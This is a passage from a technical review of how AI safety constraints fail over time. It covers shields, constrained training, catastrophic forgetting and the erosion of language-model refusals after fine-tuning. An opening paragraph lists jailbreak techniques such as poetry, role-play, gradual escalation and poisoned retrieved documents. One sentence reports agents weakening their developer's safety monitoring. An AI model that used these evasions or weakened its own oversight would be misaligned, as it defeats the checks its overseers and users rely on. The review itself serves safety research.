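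There is evidence that unfamiliar wording defeats filters. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) lists poetry, rare dialects, role-play, extreme politeness and words drawn with keyboard characters. Attackers can escalate a conversation gradually, or plant confusing text in documents that the system retrieves. The paper also cites a large public competition from 2025 in which prompt attacks succeeded against language-model agents almost every time. These are deliberate attacks on systems as they stood at the time. They make it plausible that a guard would also struggle with unfamiliar text from an updated policy, but they don't measure how much accuracy it would lose with each update.

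An external constraint is unreliable if the learning system has permission to edit it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### What the NIST proof shows

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by Vassilev, one of its senior scientists. The theorem in the paper is narrower than the announcement's claim that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, so some prompt will always make an AI system disregard its rules.

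The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. It also assumes a checker that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The argument then has four steps:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence.
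2. For a prompt *x* and a number *n*, take the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first *x* for which the checker accepts the statement. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, so for large *n* it is much shorter than *n* bits.
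4. If the program ever printed an *x*, a short program would have produced *x*, and the accepted statement would be false. The checker therefore never accepts the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true for infinitely many of them.

No checker, then, can certify a particular fact about the length of the programs that output certain prompts. Vassilev concludes from this, in a single sentence, that some adversarial prompts (jailbreaks) will evade any policy. This doesn't follow from the four steps. A filter that rejects every prompt lets no attack through, yet the theorem applies to it too. The paper also defines the forbidden prompts as those the policy blocks, so the proof never produces a harmful prompt that gets past the filter.

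A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. Such a system has finitely many forbidden prompts, and short programs may be able to output all of them. In that case, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt, and the checker is right not to accept it. The proof counts this case as satisfying the theorem, although it includes no true statement that the checker fails to accept.

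*Pandora's Toolbox* comes closer to NIST's conclusion because it concerns the decision to block or allow, though for programs rather than prompts. Neither result affects a shield with a finite model, such as the water tank's, because an algorithm can examine all 602 game states and decide each one. The results also don't show that filters get worse over time, since any gap the theorems imply already exists on the day of release.

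NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. NIST recommends that developers constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails to block what they find, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. Under this advice, the external constraint also has to keep changing after release.

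### Shields for a set of possible environments

Engineers can prepare a shield for change by computing it for many possible environments at once. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does this, and its guarantee holds if the true probabilities lie inside the estimated ranges. The delivery robot's range ended at about 0.0018, but the probability with worn wheels is 0.01, so a robust shield that uses only the old data is also out of date.

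The engineers could extend the range to 0.01 before they release the robot, but the shield would then be stricter than necessary while the wheels are new. If the rule allows a total risk of 5%, the shield can permit 51 steps along the edge when the risk is known to be 0.001 per step, but only five when it has to allow for 0.01.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields in six simulated environments, including a small Pac-Man maze where the player had to avoid the ghost with at least 95% probability. They estimated the ranges using between 10 and 20,000 samples per combination of state and action, with an overall confidence of 95%. Shields that relied on single best estimates often allowed violations when the samples were small or moderate.

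The robust shields met the required level of safety wherever the researchers could build them. They earned less reward than a shield with perfect knowledge when there were few samples, but came close to it as the number of samples grew. In a harder version of the maze, where the player sometimes slips, the smallest samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could satisfy the rule. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, which is too few to tell a 5% failure rate from an 8% one, so the guarantee rests mainly on the proof.

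Ranges also have to cover events that have never happened, because no amount of data can show that an event is impossible. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a shield without a list of possible events, they therefore assume that every possible event has at least a known minimum probability. If the probability that the robot's tyres burst is below that minimum, the shield may not account for a burst at all.

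### Shields that learn their model

A shield can also learn its model while the system runs. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano et al., 2022) presents an algorithm that starts with no model. It records what the agent does and what happens next, and builds a small automaton from these records. It merges two situations if long enough sequences of events from both look the same. If a robot once fell after turning left at a landing, the shield can block a left turn at a similar landing that the robot has never visited. The system regularly rebuilds the shield from the latest automaton.

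The shield treats untried actions as safe, because blocking them would stop the agent from learning anything. It therefore can't prevent most first accidents. The guarantee holds only in the limit, once the agent has explored all available actions in episodes long enough to reach every state.

Waga and colleagues compared this shield with ordinary learning on seven tasks, with 30 runs of each. The shield reduced the number of training episodes with unwanted behaviour on every task, including by about 77% in a car-racing game. The finished racing controller also earned a higher average reward, 622 compared with 376 without the shield. The worst result came from a task in which a robot has to reach a goal without touching the walls or another robot. Unwanted training episodes fell from 6,996 to 5,623, but the finished controller's reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07, and the share of safe episodes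 fell from 80% to 73%. The algorithm probably merged situations that were different, which led the shield to block useful actions. The extra computation lengthened a training run by up to about two and a half hours.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume more prior knowledge. They specify in advance which states can follow which, so the shield only has to estimate the probabilities. It keeps a range for each probability, narrows the ranges as data comes in, and recomputes the permitted actions every 1,000 episodes. The shield permits an action if, under the worst values in the ranges, the agent could still stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action meets this standard, the shield permits those that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

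The standard version has no statistical guarantee from a finite amount of data, and its estimates become exact only as visits to every transition increase without limit. The agent also ignores the shield at random on 5% of its training steps. Without these unshielded steps, the agent stopped exploring as soon as the shield had found one acceptable route, and on two of the five tasks it missed better ones.

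In the task where results differed most, an agent collects rewards at checkpoints around a gravity well that can pull it in. Each figure is an average over 100 runs.

| Gravity-well task | Reward of the final policy | Chance of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield with the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Shield that learns the probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |

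The learned shield was about as safe as the one with perfect knowledge, but the agent received less than half as much reward. Part of this trade-off depends on how many steps ahead the shield checks. Increasing this horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also reduced the agent's reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

A shield that learns can also be wrong while it is learning. In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, the agent visited high-reward states more often, so the shield's estimates for them had narrower ranges. The shield therefore rated these states as safer than those it had little data on, and it kept the agent on a flawed early route even when a safer one might have existed.

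More frequent updates led to more unsafe episodes in the aircraft task. With an update every 250 episodes, 12.9% of the final episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.0% for an update every 2,000. The gravity task showed the opposite effect, with 0.0% unsafe episodes at the shorter interval and 8.2% at the longer one. Brorholt and colleagues found no interval that worked best on every task. Updates also disturb the policy by suddenly changing which actions are permitted. On three of the tasks, rewards dropped after updates and recovered as the policy adapted.

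Brorholt and colleagues state that their results assume an environment that never changes. Their method counts every observation since the start, so old observations slow its response to a change. Suppose the delivery robot has recorded 10 falls in 10,000 edge steps, and its wheels then wear until the true risk is 0.01. A simple average over all its data passes the threshold of 0.005 only after about 8,000 more edge steps and about 80 more falls. Discarding old data would speed this up, but it would make the estimates less precise, and the shield would still need falls to learn from.

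### Shields that adapt within a proof

A robot can learn about its brakes without any accidents if it measures how quickly it slows down. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that use such measurements. An expert writes equations for the physical system, leaving the unknown quantities as symbols, and then uses software to help prove that the system is safe for all values within certain bounds. The proof is finished before the system starts, and only the bounds change during operation.

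Their main example is a train that must stop before a given point. Its actual acceleration is *θu* + *φ*, where *u* is the commanded acceleration and *θ* and *φ* are unknown. If the strongest braking command has magnitude *B*, the train is guaranteed to brake at a rate of at least *b* = *θ*_low·*B* − *φ*_high, where *θ*_low is the lowest possible *θ* and *φ*_high is the highest possible *φ*. At speed *v*, it can therefore stop within a distance of *v*²/(2*b*). The shield allows a command only if the train could still stop in time after the next control interval; otherwise it applies the brakes. As measurements tighten the bounds on *θ* and *φ*, *b* rises and the shield lets the train go faster.

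Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The shield subtracts this chance from a fixed safety budget, typically about one in a million. Averaging more measurements allows a tighter bound, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number. Suppose the delivery robot slows by 0.5 metres per second every second when it brakes, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1. If the shield uses its whole budget on a single measurement, it can typically count on a braking rate of only about 0.02. With 25 measurements it can count on about 0.4, and at that rate the robot needs 1.25 metres to stop from a speed of 1 metre per second.

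The learning agent may choose which measurements to combine, but it must choose without access to their values and can't reuse any of them. Otherwise it could pick the most favourable readings and cause the shield to allow too much.

Feng and colleagues prove that, if the real environment matches the equations and the assumed noise, the system stays safe indefinitely with a probability of at least 1 minus the budget, whatever the policy does. The method requires an expert to work on the model and proof, and the system must behave very cautiously until the measurements come in. Once the budget is used up, the bounds can't improve. The paper demonstrates the method in four case studies, including a train that learns to drive around a fixed circuit.

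The bounds on fixed quantities such as *θ* and *φ* can only get tighter, so they can become wrong as a machine wears out. If the robot's braking rate drops from 0.5 to 0.3 after it has taken its measurements, the shield still uses 0.4. It lets the robot drive at 1 metre per second until the stairs are 1.25 metres away, and the robot then reaches the top step at half a metre per second with its brakes fully on.

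Feng and colleagues handle environments that differ from one episode to the next by discarding the old bounds at the start of each episode and granting a new budget. The robot could likewise remeasure its brakes every morning. With a budget of one in a million per day, the total risk after 1,000 days would be about 0.1%. The robot would still be unprotected if its brakes failed later that day.

The paper handles one kind of change within an episode. On a track with an unknown slope, a measurement at one point becomes a less reliable guide to the current slope as the train moves on. The shield therefore loosens its bound with distance, at a rate set by how sharply the slope can change. A similar rule could loosen the bound on the brakes over time, if engineers knew how fast the brakes can wear. Such a rule wouldn't help with a sudden loss of grip, such as when the robot drives through spilled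 oil.

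## How is safe behaviour trained into a policy, and why can later learning remove it?

A trained constraint depends on the same weights that produce the rest of the policy's behaviour, so the safe behaviour lasts only as long as further training preserves it. The constraint has no separate rule or model that can go out of date.

### Training under a cost limit

A Markov decision process with a limit *d* on expected cost is called a constrained Markov decision process. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the training problem for a policy *π* as:

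maximise *J*(*π*) subject to *J*_C(*π*) ≤ *d*

*J*(*π*) is the expected total reward and *J*_C(*π*) is the expected total cost. If the delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 for each fall and the limit *d* is 0.01 per trip, it is allowed to fall at most once in 100 trips on average (ignoring the discount on later costs).

The simplest approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, but the right penalty is hard to choose. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot collected reward but incurred very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

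The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. It maximises *J*(*π*) − *ν*(*J*_C(*π*) − *d*), where the multiplier *ν* is the current price of a unit of cost. After each round, the algorithm updates this price:

*ν*_new = max(0, *ν* + *α*(*J*_C(*π*) − *d*))

Suppose the robot falls on 5% of its trips and *α* is 10. The penalty for falling then rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4 per round until falls become rarer, and it drops once they are below 1%.

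The penalty weight can adjust too slowly as the policy changes. In the circle task, the four-legged robot roughly respected its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 rounds. Its violations then rose sharply because the penalty weight was still too low for a robot that could run. In simpler tasks, Achiam and colleagues started with a penalty weight of 1,000, which kept the policy under the limit but could greatly reduce the reward.

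Constrained policy optimization (CPO) calculates the penalty for cost from scratch at every update. It uses data from the current policy to estimate how a small change in the policy's weights would affect reward and cost. It picks the change that raises reward the most while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. The new policy must stay close to the old one because the estimates are reliable only for small changes. If the policy has already broken the limit and no small change can fix this, CPO makes an update aimed only at reducing cost.

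Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one such update can exceed the limit:

*J*_C(*π*_new) ≤ *d* + √(2*δ*) · *γε* / (1 − *γ*)²

Here *δ* is the largest permitted difference between the old and new policies, *γ* is the discount, and *ε* measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change the expected cost in any one state. The bound can be loose. With *δ* = 0.01, *γ* = 0.99 and *ε* = 0.01, it allows a cost of 14 above the limit. For comparison, a policy that broke the rule at every step would have a total cost of 100. In the experiments, CPO kept costs close to the limit in every task. The proof covers the ideal update, but the practical algorithm relies on approximations and samples.

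### What an average leaves out

A limit on expected cost can permit a policy that is certain to cause harm in some situations. Suppose 1% of the robot's deliveries go to an office beside the stairs, and the robot falls on every one of those trips but never elsewhere. It averages one fall per 100 trips, which exactly meets the limit. If the company moves its post room next to that office and 20% of deliveries go there, the same policy leads to 20 falls per 100 trips. A shield would block the step that causes the fall, however rarely the robot visited that office.

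Training under a cost limit also doesn't preserve safe behaviour that the current task doesn't require. On a floor without stairs, the robot can't fall, so its measured cost is zero. Under the Lagrangian method, the penalty for a fall drops to zero, and training then only maximises reward. CPO also makes no correction, because no change in the weights appears to raise the cost. The robot can therefore lose its habit of avoiding stairs while meeting its cost limit at every update.

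### How language models learn to refuse

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good answer, and training raises the probability of that answer. For harmful requests, the good answer is a refusal. Developers usually follow this with preference training, which makes the answers people prefer more likely, often through reinforcement learning.

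For example, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, extra safety training on up to about 10,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal written by GPT-4o. Afterwards the models answered none of the harmful requests in a standard test. But this training optimises an average over its examples, so good results on typical requests don't guarantee a refusal when a harmful request is worded unusually.

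### Why new training can erase an old rule

A neural network learns by following a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of error on the current task. If *L*_B is the loss on the new task and *η* is the step size, each update is:

*θ*_new = *θ* − *η*∇*L*_B(*θ*)

This formula does not include the old rule. If increasing a weight lowers the loss on the new task, training increases it, even if the robot's stair avoidance depended on the weight's old value. Once a policy has fully learned the old rule, its loss on that rule is at a minimum, so small changes to the weights can only leave that loss the same or raise it.

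Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) showed this with handwritten digits in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They trained a network on images with the pixels shuffled in one fixed order, then on images shuffled in another. Errors on the first set rose steeply as soon as training switched to the second. Mixing both sets during training avoids the problem because the combined loss covers both tasks. But this requires keeping the old data and training on it again, which becomes impractical as tasks accumulate.

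### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) as a way to protect an old task without its data. They add a penalty to the loss on the new task:

*L*(*θ*) = *L*_B(*θ*) + Σ (*λ*/2) *F*_i (*θ*_i − *θ**_i)²

The sum runs over all weights, *θ**_i is the value of weight *i* after the old task, and *λ* sets the importance of the old task as a whole. *F*_i is the weight's Fisher information, the average squared rate at which the log-probability of the network's output changes with that weight. It is large if a small change in the weight noticeably alters the network's output. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

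On the shuffled digits, a network trained with EWC learned the new task and kept the old one, whereas an equal penalty on every weight constrained the network too much to learn the new task. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring up to one point per game for human-level play. The network's total never reached one point without EWC, but with it the network learned several games, though it did worse than ten separate networks.

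The Fisher values also underestimated the importance of some weights. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise only where these values predicted no effect, the game score still fell. This is a particular concern for safety because a weight may matter only in a rare situation that the data barely covers, such as a wet landing at the top of the stairs.

Even with perfect Fisher values, a strong enough new task can outweigh the penalty. Suppose a policy has a single weight *w*, which is 0 after safety training, and the policy is safe as long as *w* stays within 0.5 of zero. The new task pulls *w* towards 2 with strength *k*, and EWC pulls it back towards 0 with strength 4. The total loss is (*k*/2)(*w* − 2)² + (4/2)*w*². It is lowest where *k*(*w* − 2) + 4*w* = 0, which gives:

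*w* = 2*k*/(*k* + 4)

For *k* = 1, the weight settles at 0.4 and the policy is still safe. For *k* = 4, it settles at 1.0 and the policy is unsafe. The policy becomes unsafe when *k* exceeds 4/3.

A stronger EWC penalty only raises this threshold. With a penalty strength of 12, the policy stays safe up to *k* = 4, but a new task with *k* = 1 then moves the weight only to about 0.15, so the policy learns very little of it. Whatever strength the developer picks, a task with more than a third of that strength makes the policy unsafe. A system that learns after release may meet tasks whose strength nobody knew when the penalty was set.

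Repeated updates can have the same effect as one strong task. Suppose that after each update the developer replaces the old penalty with one centred on the latest weight. The first update with *k* = 1 moves the weight to 0.4, and a second update on the same task moves it to 0.72, which is unsafe. Kirkpatrick and colleagues avoid this by keeping a penalty for every earlier task. In the example, keeping the original penalty alongside the new one holds the weight at 0.4.

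EWC also depends on identifying when one task ends and the next begins, because that is when it records the weights to protect. Kirkpatrick and colleagues built a separate component to recognise which Atari game was being played, and Coursey and colleagues assume that their robots are notified of each change. A system that learns from a steady stream of user data may have no clear task boundaries.

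### Why do language models lose their refusals?

Language models can stop refusing harmful requests after training on entirely harmless examples. Guo and colleagues saw this after fine-tuning on only 100 ordinary instructions and answers. At least four explanations are possible, and experiments can test each one.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What experiments should find |
|---|---|---|
| Direct conflict | The new examples or rewards favour behaviour that safety training discouraged | Refusals survive if the training data has no such conflict |
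| Plain forgetting | New training overwrites whatever produced the refusals | Other skills suffer too, and the model has to learn to refuse again |
| Elasticity | The model drifts back towards its pretrained behaviour | Its answers become more like those of the pretrained model |
| Shallow safety training | Safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer | Supplying the opening words of a refusal restores the rest |

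To test the effect of direct conflict, Guo and colleagues ranked harmless examples by how closely their gradients matched those of openly harmful ones. They then trained Llama on only the 100 examples with the least conflict. For a version with 256 extra safety examples, attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% after training on 100 random examples. With a different ranking method, the rate was 61.8%. Conflict therefore makes the damage worse, but refusals also break down when there is little conflict.

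These tests used supervised fine-tuning, but a reward can conflict with a safety rule much more directly. In the robot tasks of Achiam and colleagues, the highest-reward behaviour broke the limit, so training without the limit led to violations. A similar conflict might arise in a language model trained on user ratings if users rated refusals poorly.

The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning simply makes a model forget its safe behaviour. Other skills did suffer, with Llama's accuracy on a set of science questions falling from 90.9% to 77.4% after the same kind of fine-tuning. But ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%, which suggests that the model had kept much of what it needs to refuse. Guo and colleagues also decoded the intermediate results in the network's layers. The signal for a refusal still grew stronger from layer to layer, but the signal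 for a compliant answer now grew earlier and ended up stronger.

They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the last stage of the computation, where the model turns its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. Their evidence is that copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing over complying. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost nothing happens between the final layer and the choice of the next token, so copying that layer is bound to transfer most of the preference. Copying earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it means the later layers of the damaged model were undoing the refusal.

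#### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a program that compresses all its training data. They derive that when the model is trained on a small new dataset, its compression of each older dataset gets worse at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. Because there is far more pretraining data than safety data, the model loses its safety behaviour much faster than its pretrained behaviour. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

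In one experiment, researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster, and the decline then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Because unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly, the experiment can't show whether a model was returning to its pretrained behaviour or just learning from the new data.

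Guo and colleagues found the opposite pattern with harmless data. Models with about 10,000 extra safety examples had a lower attack success rate after fine-tuning than models with 256, for both model families and both sets of harmless data. In one comparison on Llama, the rates were 59.6% and 85.7%. This also fits the spring analogy, since more safety data means a stiffer spring, but the analogy then makes it hard to explain why more safe training led to a faster decline in the experiment with unsafe data.

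Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for elasticity with harmless data. They measured the size of the gradient each example produced, then fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples with either large or medium gradients. For Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on large-gradient examples, but only to 5.8% after training on medium-gradient ones. Training on large-gradient examples also left the model's output probabilities closer to those of the pretrained model, with a KL divergence of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for medium-gradient examples.

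This fits elasticity, but without the distance before fine-tuning, it doesn't show that either model moved back towards the pretrained one. Bach and colleagues also compared the direction of the gradients with the direction back to the pretrained weights. In parts of the final layer, large gradients pointed that way slightly more often, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41, but there was no such link in the middle layers. Many of the large-gradient examples were tasks with very short answers, such as classification, which differ from the long answers these models normally give, so part of the damage may come from a change of format.

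#### Shallow safety training

A language model generates each token based on the ones before it. If safety training mostly taught the model to begin with "I'm sorry", a small change in the probability of those words could turn a refusal into a full answer. Guo and colleagues tested this by starting the damaged model's answers with an apology, without changing any weights. The attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version trained with about 10,000 safety examples, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version trained with 256, which often apologised and then helped anyway.

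The loss of the opening words therefore accounts for most of the damage in one version and just over half in the other. Guo and colleagues see this as further evidence that the model's safety knowledge survived, since an apology contains no such knowledge. But a model without any safety training might also continue an apology with a refusal, because that is how such sentences usually continue. Running the same test on such a model would show how much of the recovery comes from earlier safety training.

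### Why avoiding the sensitive directions may not be enough

Some defences try to prevent new training from changing the weights in ways that affect safety. A direction here is a combination of changes to many weights at once, and it is sensitive if a small step along it strongly affects refusals. An update is orthogonal to the sensitive directions if it has no component along any of them.

Even a large model may need such a defence. If 1,000 directions out of 8 billion are sensitive, a random update has on average only one eight-millionth of its squared length in them. But in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that real updates aren't random, and that an update that starts out orthogonal to the sensitive directions may not stay that way.

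An example with two weights shows how this can happen. Let *u* be how much the delivery robot has sped up since its release, and *s* how far its route has shifted towards the stairs. Both start at 0, and only *s* affects safety. Suppose the training loss is:

*L* = ½(*u* − 1)² − *cus*

At first, training changes only *u*, because shifting the route brings no benefit at the old speed. A check of the first update would therefore have found no movement towards the stairs. As the robot gets faster, a tighter route starts to save time, and the last term increases *s*. After a short training time *t*, *u* is about *t* and *s* is about *ct*²/2. If harm grows with the square of *s*, it grows with *t*⁴, so doubling the training time causes about 16 times as much harm.

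Springer and colleagues state three conditions under which this happens in general:

- A small number of directions account for nearly all of the model's sensitivity on safety.
- The first updates are almost orthogonal to those directions.
- The curvature of the new task's loss bends later updates towards them, as the term *cus* does in the example.

They conclude that damage to safety then grows at least as fast as *t*⁴ early in training. The example behaves this way, but their general proof has a gap because it subtracts an error term that can grow as *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ when *t* is small. If both terms have a coefficient of 1, at *t* = 0.1 the error term is 0.001 and the predicted damage is 0.0001, so the proof doesn't guarantee any damage.

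Their experiments support parts of the argument. Sensitivity on safety was concentrated in a few directions. When they retrained all the weights of two small models, datasets that caused more harm generally moved the weights further along those directions. They didn't measure the bending of later updates or test the *t*⁴ growth.

Fine-tuning also didn't make every model less safe. Springer and colleagues rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after training on 100 maths problems with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The same training raised Qwen3 1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.63.

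The argument is strongest against a defence that checks orthogonality only once, before training starts. In the two-weight example, a developer who instead removes the *s* component from every update keeps *s* at zero. This second defence fails only if the developer has picked the wrong directions or if the sensitive directions change during training. Guo and colleagues found signs of such a change. After training on 100 harmless examples, the peak sensitivity of refusals rose 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer and fell in the middle layers. This change in strength doesn't prove that the directions moved, but it suggests that a developer would need to remeasure them during training.

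## How much safety do control agents lose when their task changes?

Robots trained to respect a safety limit tend to break it more often just after their task changes, even if the limit stays the same. The main evidence comes from Coursey and colleagues, who trained simulated robots on sequences of tasks and recorded their rewards and violations. All the constraints in these experiments were trained.

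### Three robots with fixed safety rules

The first robot, the half-cheetah, has two legs and earns reward for running forward. Each time step above its speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second counts as one safety violation. After every million training steps, the researchers remove a leg or put one back. Over eight periods, it trains four times with both legs, twice without its back leg and twice without its front leg.

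The ant has four legs and goes through the same sequence, but it loses both front legs or both back legs at once. Its speed limit is about 2.6 metres per second.

The third robot is an arm that turns off a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three tasks. The task changes every two million steps. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, or 90 if it lies flat.

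Coursey and colleagues tested eight training methods, with five random seeds each:

- **PPO** maximises reward and ignores cost.
- **CPO**, **PPO-Lag** and **CPPO-PID** train under a cost limit. PPO-Lag is a Lagrangian method. CPPO-PID is a variant whose penalty also responds to how fast the cost is rising.
- **PPO with EWC** adds the EWC penalty to PPO but still ignores cost.
- **Experience replay** mixes stored data from earlier tasks into each update. It ran out of memory on the ant and the arm.
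- **Safe EWC**, one of the paper's two new methods, combines EWC with a penalty of 5 points of reward per unit of cost.
- **CF-EWC**, the other new method, leaves the reward alone and gives more protection to weights linked to low-cost behaviour.

The table shows averages over all tasks and seeds. Forgetting is the drop in reward between visits to a task, as a share of the reward gained during training.

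| Method | Half-cheetah: reward | Half-cheetah: forgetting | Half-cheetah: total cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 0.89 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 0.85 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 0.12 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 0.01 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 0.88 | 130,253 |
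| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 0.14 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 0.79 | 126,259 |

On the half-cheetah, CPO cut the total cost from PPO's 7,368 to 496 but forgot the most. Safe EWC had the lowest cost and less than a third of CPO's forgetting. EWC without a cost penalty hardly reduced violations, because the behaviour it protected was running fast.

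No method did well on the arm task. CPO completed 85% of its attempts but kept knocking the mug. Safe EWC had a much lower safety penalty but completed only 14% of its attempts.

Safe EWC used the same penalty weight for all three robots, which may explain part of this. A running robot can lose at most 5 points per step, while the arm loses 450 points for each step that a mug lies flat. The arm may have learned to keep away from the mug and therefore from the target behind it.

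The methods with a cost limit may have faced a similar problem. The formula limits the total cost of an episode to 25, which over 500 steps allows an average tilt of only 0.05 degrees (ignoring the discount). Coursey and colleagues instead describe the limit as tolerating a tilt of 25 degrees. Such a strict limit could be why PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID almost never completed a task.

### What happens at the moment of change

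CPO's violations jumped when the arm first switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task came back later in the sequence. The rule about the mug was the same throughout. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes.

The first jump is weak evidence of forgetting. The arm had never reached for the button, so it may not yet have learned how to get past the mug on that route. The second jump is stronger evidence because the arm had already practised the button task for two million steps. The paper plots both jumps but doesn't report their size, so how much of its earlier safe behaviour the arm lost is unclear.

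Safe EWC's cost curve showed no comparable jump at these two changes. But its total cost over the whole button task was 42,172, compared with 8,388 for CPO and 4,296 for PPO, which ignored the mug. Safe EWC also pushed the button on only 39% of attempts, while PPO and CPO pushed it on every attempt. A smooth transition is therefore a poor guide to a method's safety over the rest of the task.

The results for each task also weaken the case for CPO. Its total cost was higher than PPO's on the button and drawer tasks, so its lower average comes entirely from the tap task.

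The running robots also violated their speed limits more at the start of a new task, whichever method trained them, though those trained with Safe EWC violated them less then than those trained with CPO. Forgetting is one possible cause, but a change of body could have the same effect, because leg movements that keep a damaged robot below the limit may push an intact one above it.

### Why protecting low-cost weights failed

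CF-EWC was meant to let the robot forget unsafe behaviour and keep the rest. When it calculates each weight's importance, it multiplies the contribution of each step from the old task by 1/(*c* + 1), where *c* is that step's cost. On the ant, its total cost was 11,209, compared with 11,062 for PPO with EWC. On the other two robots, its total cost was only about 2–3% lower than that of PPO with EWC.

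The main reason is probably that CF-EWC never penalises a violation on the current task. The robot still gets more reward by running faster, and EWC only limits how far the weights move from their old values.

The old parameter values that CF-EWC preserves may not contain much safe behaviour either. CF-EWC measures importance in the last episode of each task, when the robot has already learned to run fast. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot is speeding and 0 if it isn't, and a speeding step counts half as much as a safe one. If the robot were speeding at every step, all the importance values would be halved, and CF-EWC would be ordinary EWC with a weaker penalty.

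Coursey and colleagues also moved Safe EWC's cost penalty from the reward to the loss. The total cost rose from 393 to 6,423, which they attribute to the penalty being too weak compared with the other terms. But the reward, forgetting and cost all match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit, so the penalty probably had no effect. This would happen if the recorded cost entered the loss as a constant, because a constant has no gradient.

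### How much do the numbers prove?

The difference between Safe EWC and CPO on the half-cheetah is small compared with the spread in the results. Safe EWC's total cost was 393 with a standard deviation of 452, and CPO's was 496 with a standard deviation of 110. The difference is clearer on the ant, where the total cost was 312 ± 66 for Safe EWC and 886 ± 86 for CPO.

Even that difference doesn't show that Safe EWC retained the rule better, because the two methods had different targets. Safe EWC loses reward for every violation, while CPO may speed for up to 25 steps per episode without exceeding its limit. CPO's total costs on the ant's three tasks were nearly equal, between 872 and 914, as expected from a policy that stays near its limit throughout.

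The experiments also do not show whether EWC contributes to Safe EWC's results. On the half-cheetah, adding EWC to PPO left normalised forgetting at 0.242, and adding the cost penalty as well reduced it to 0.180. The experiments did not include PPO with the penalty but without EWC. If that version did equally well, the penalty alone would explain the improvement.

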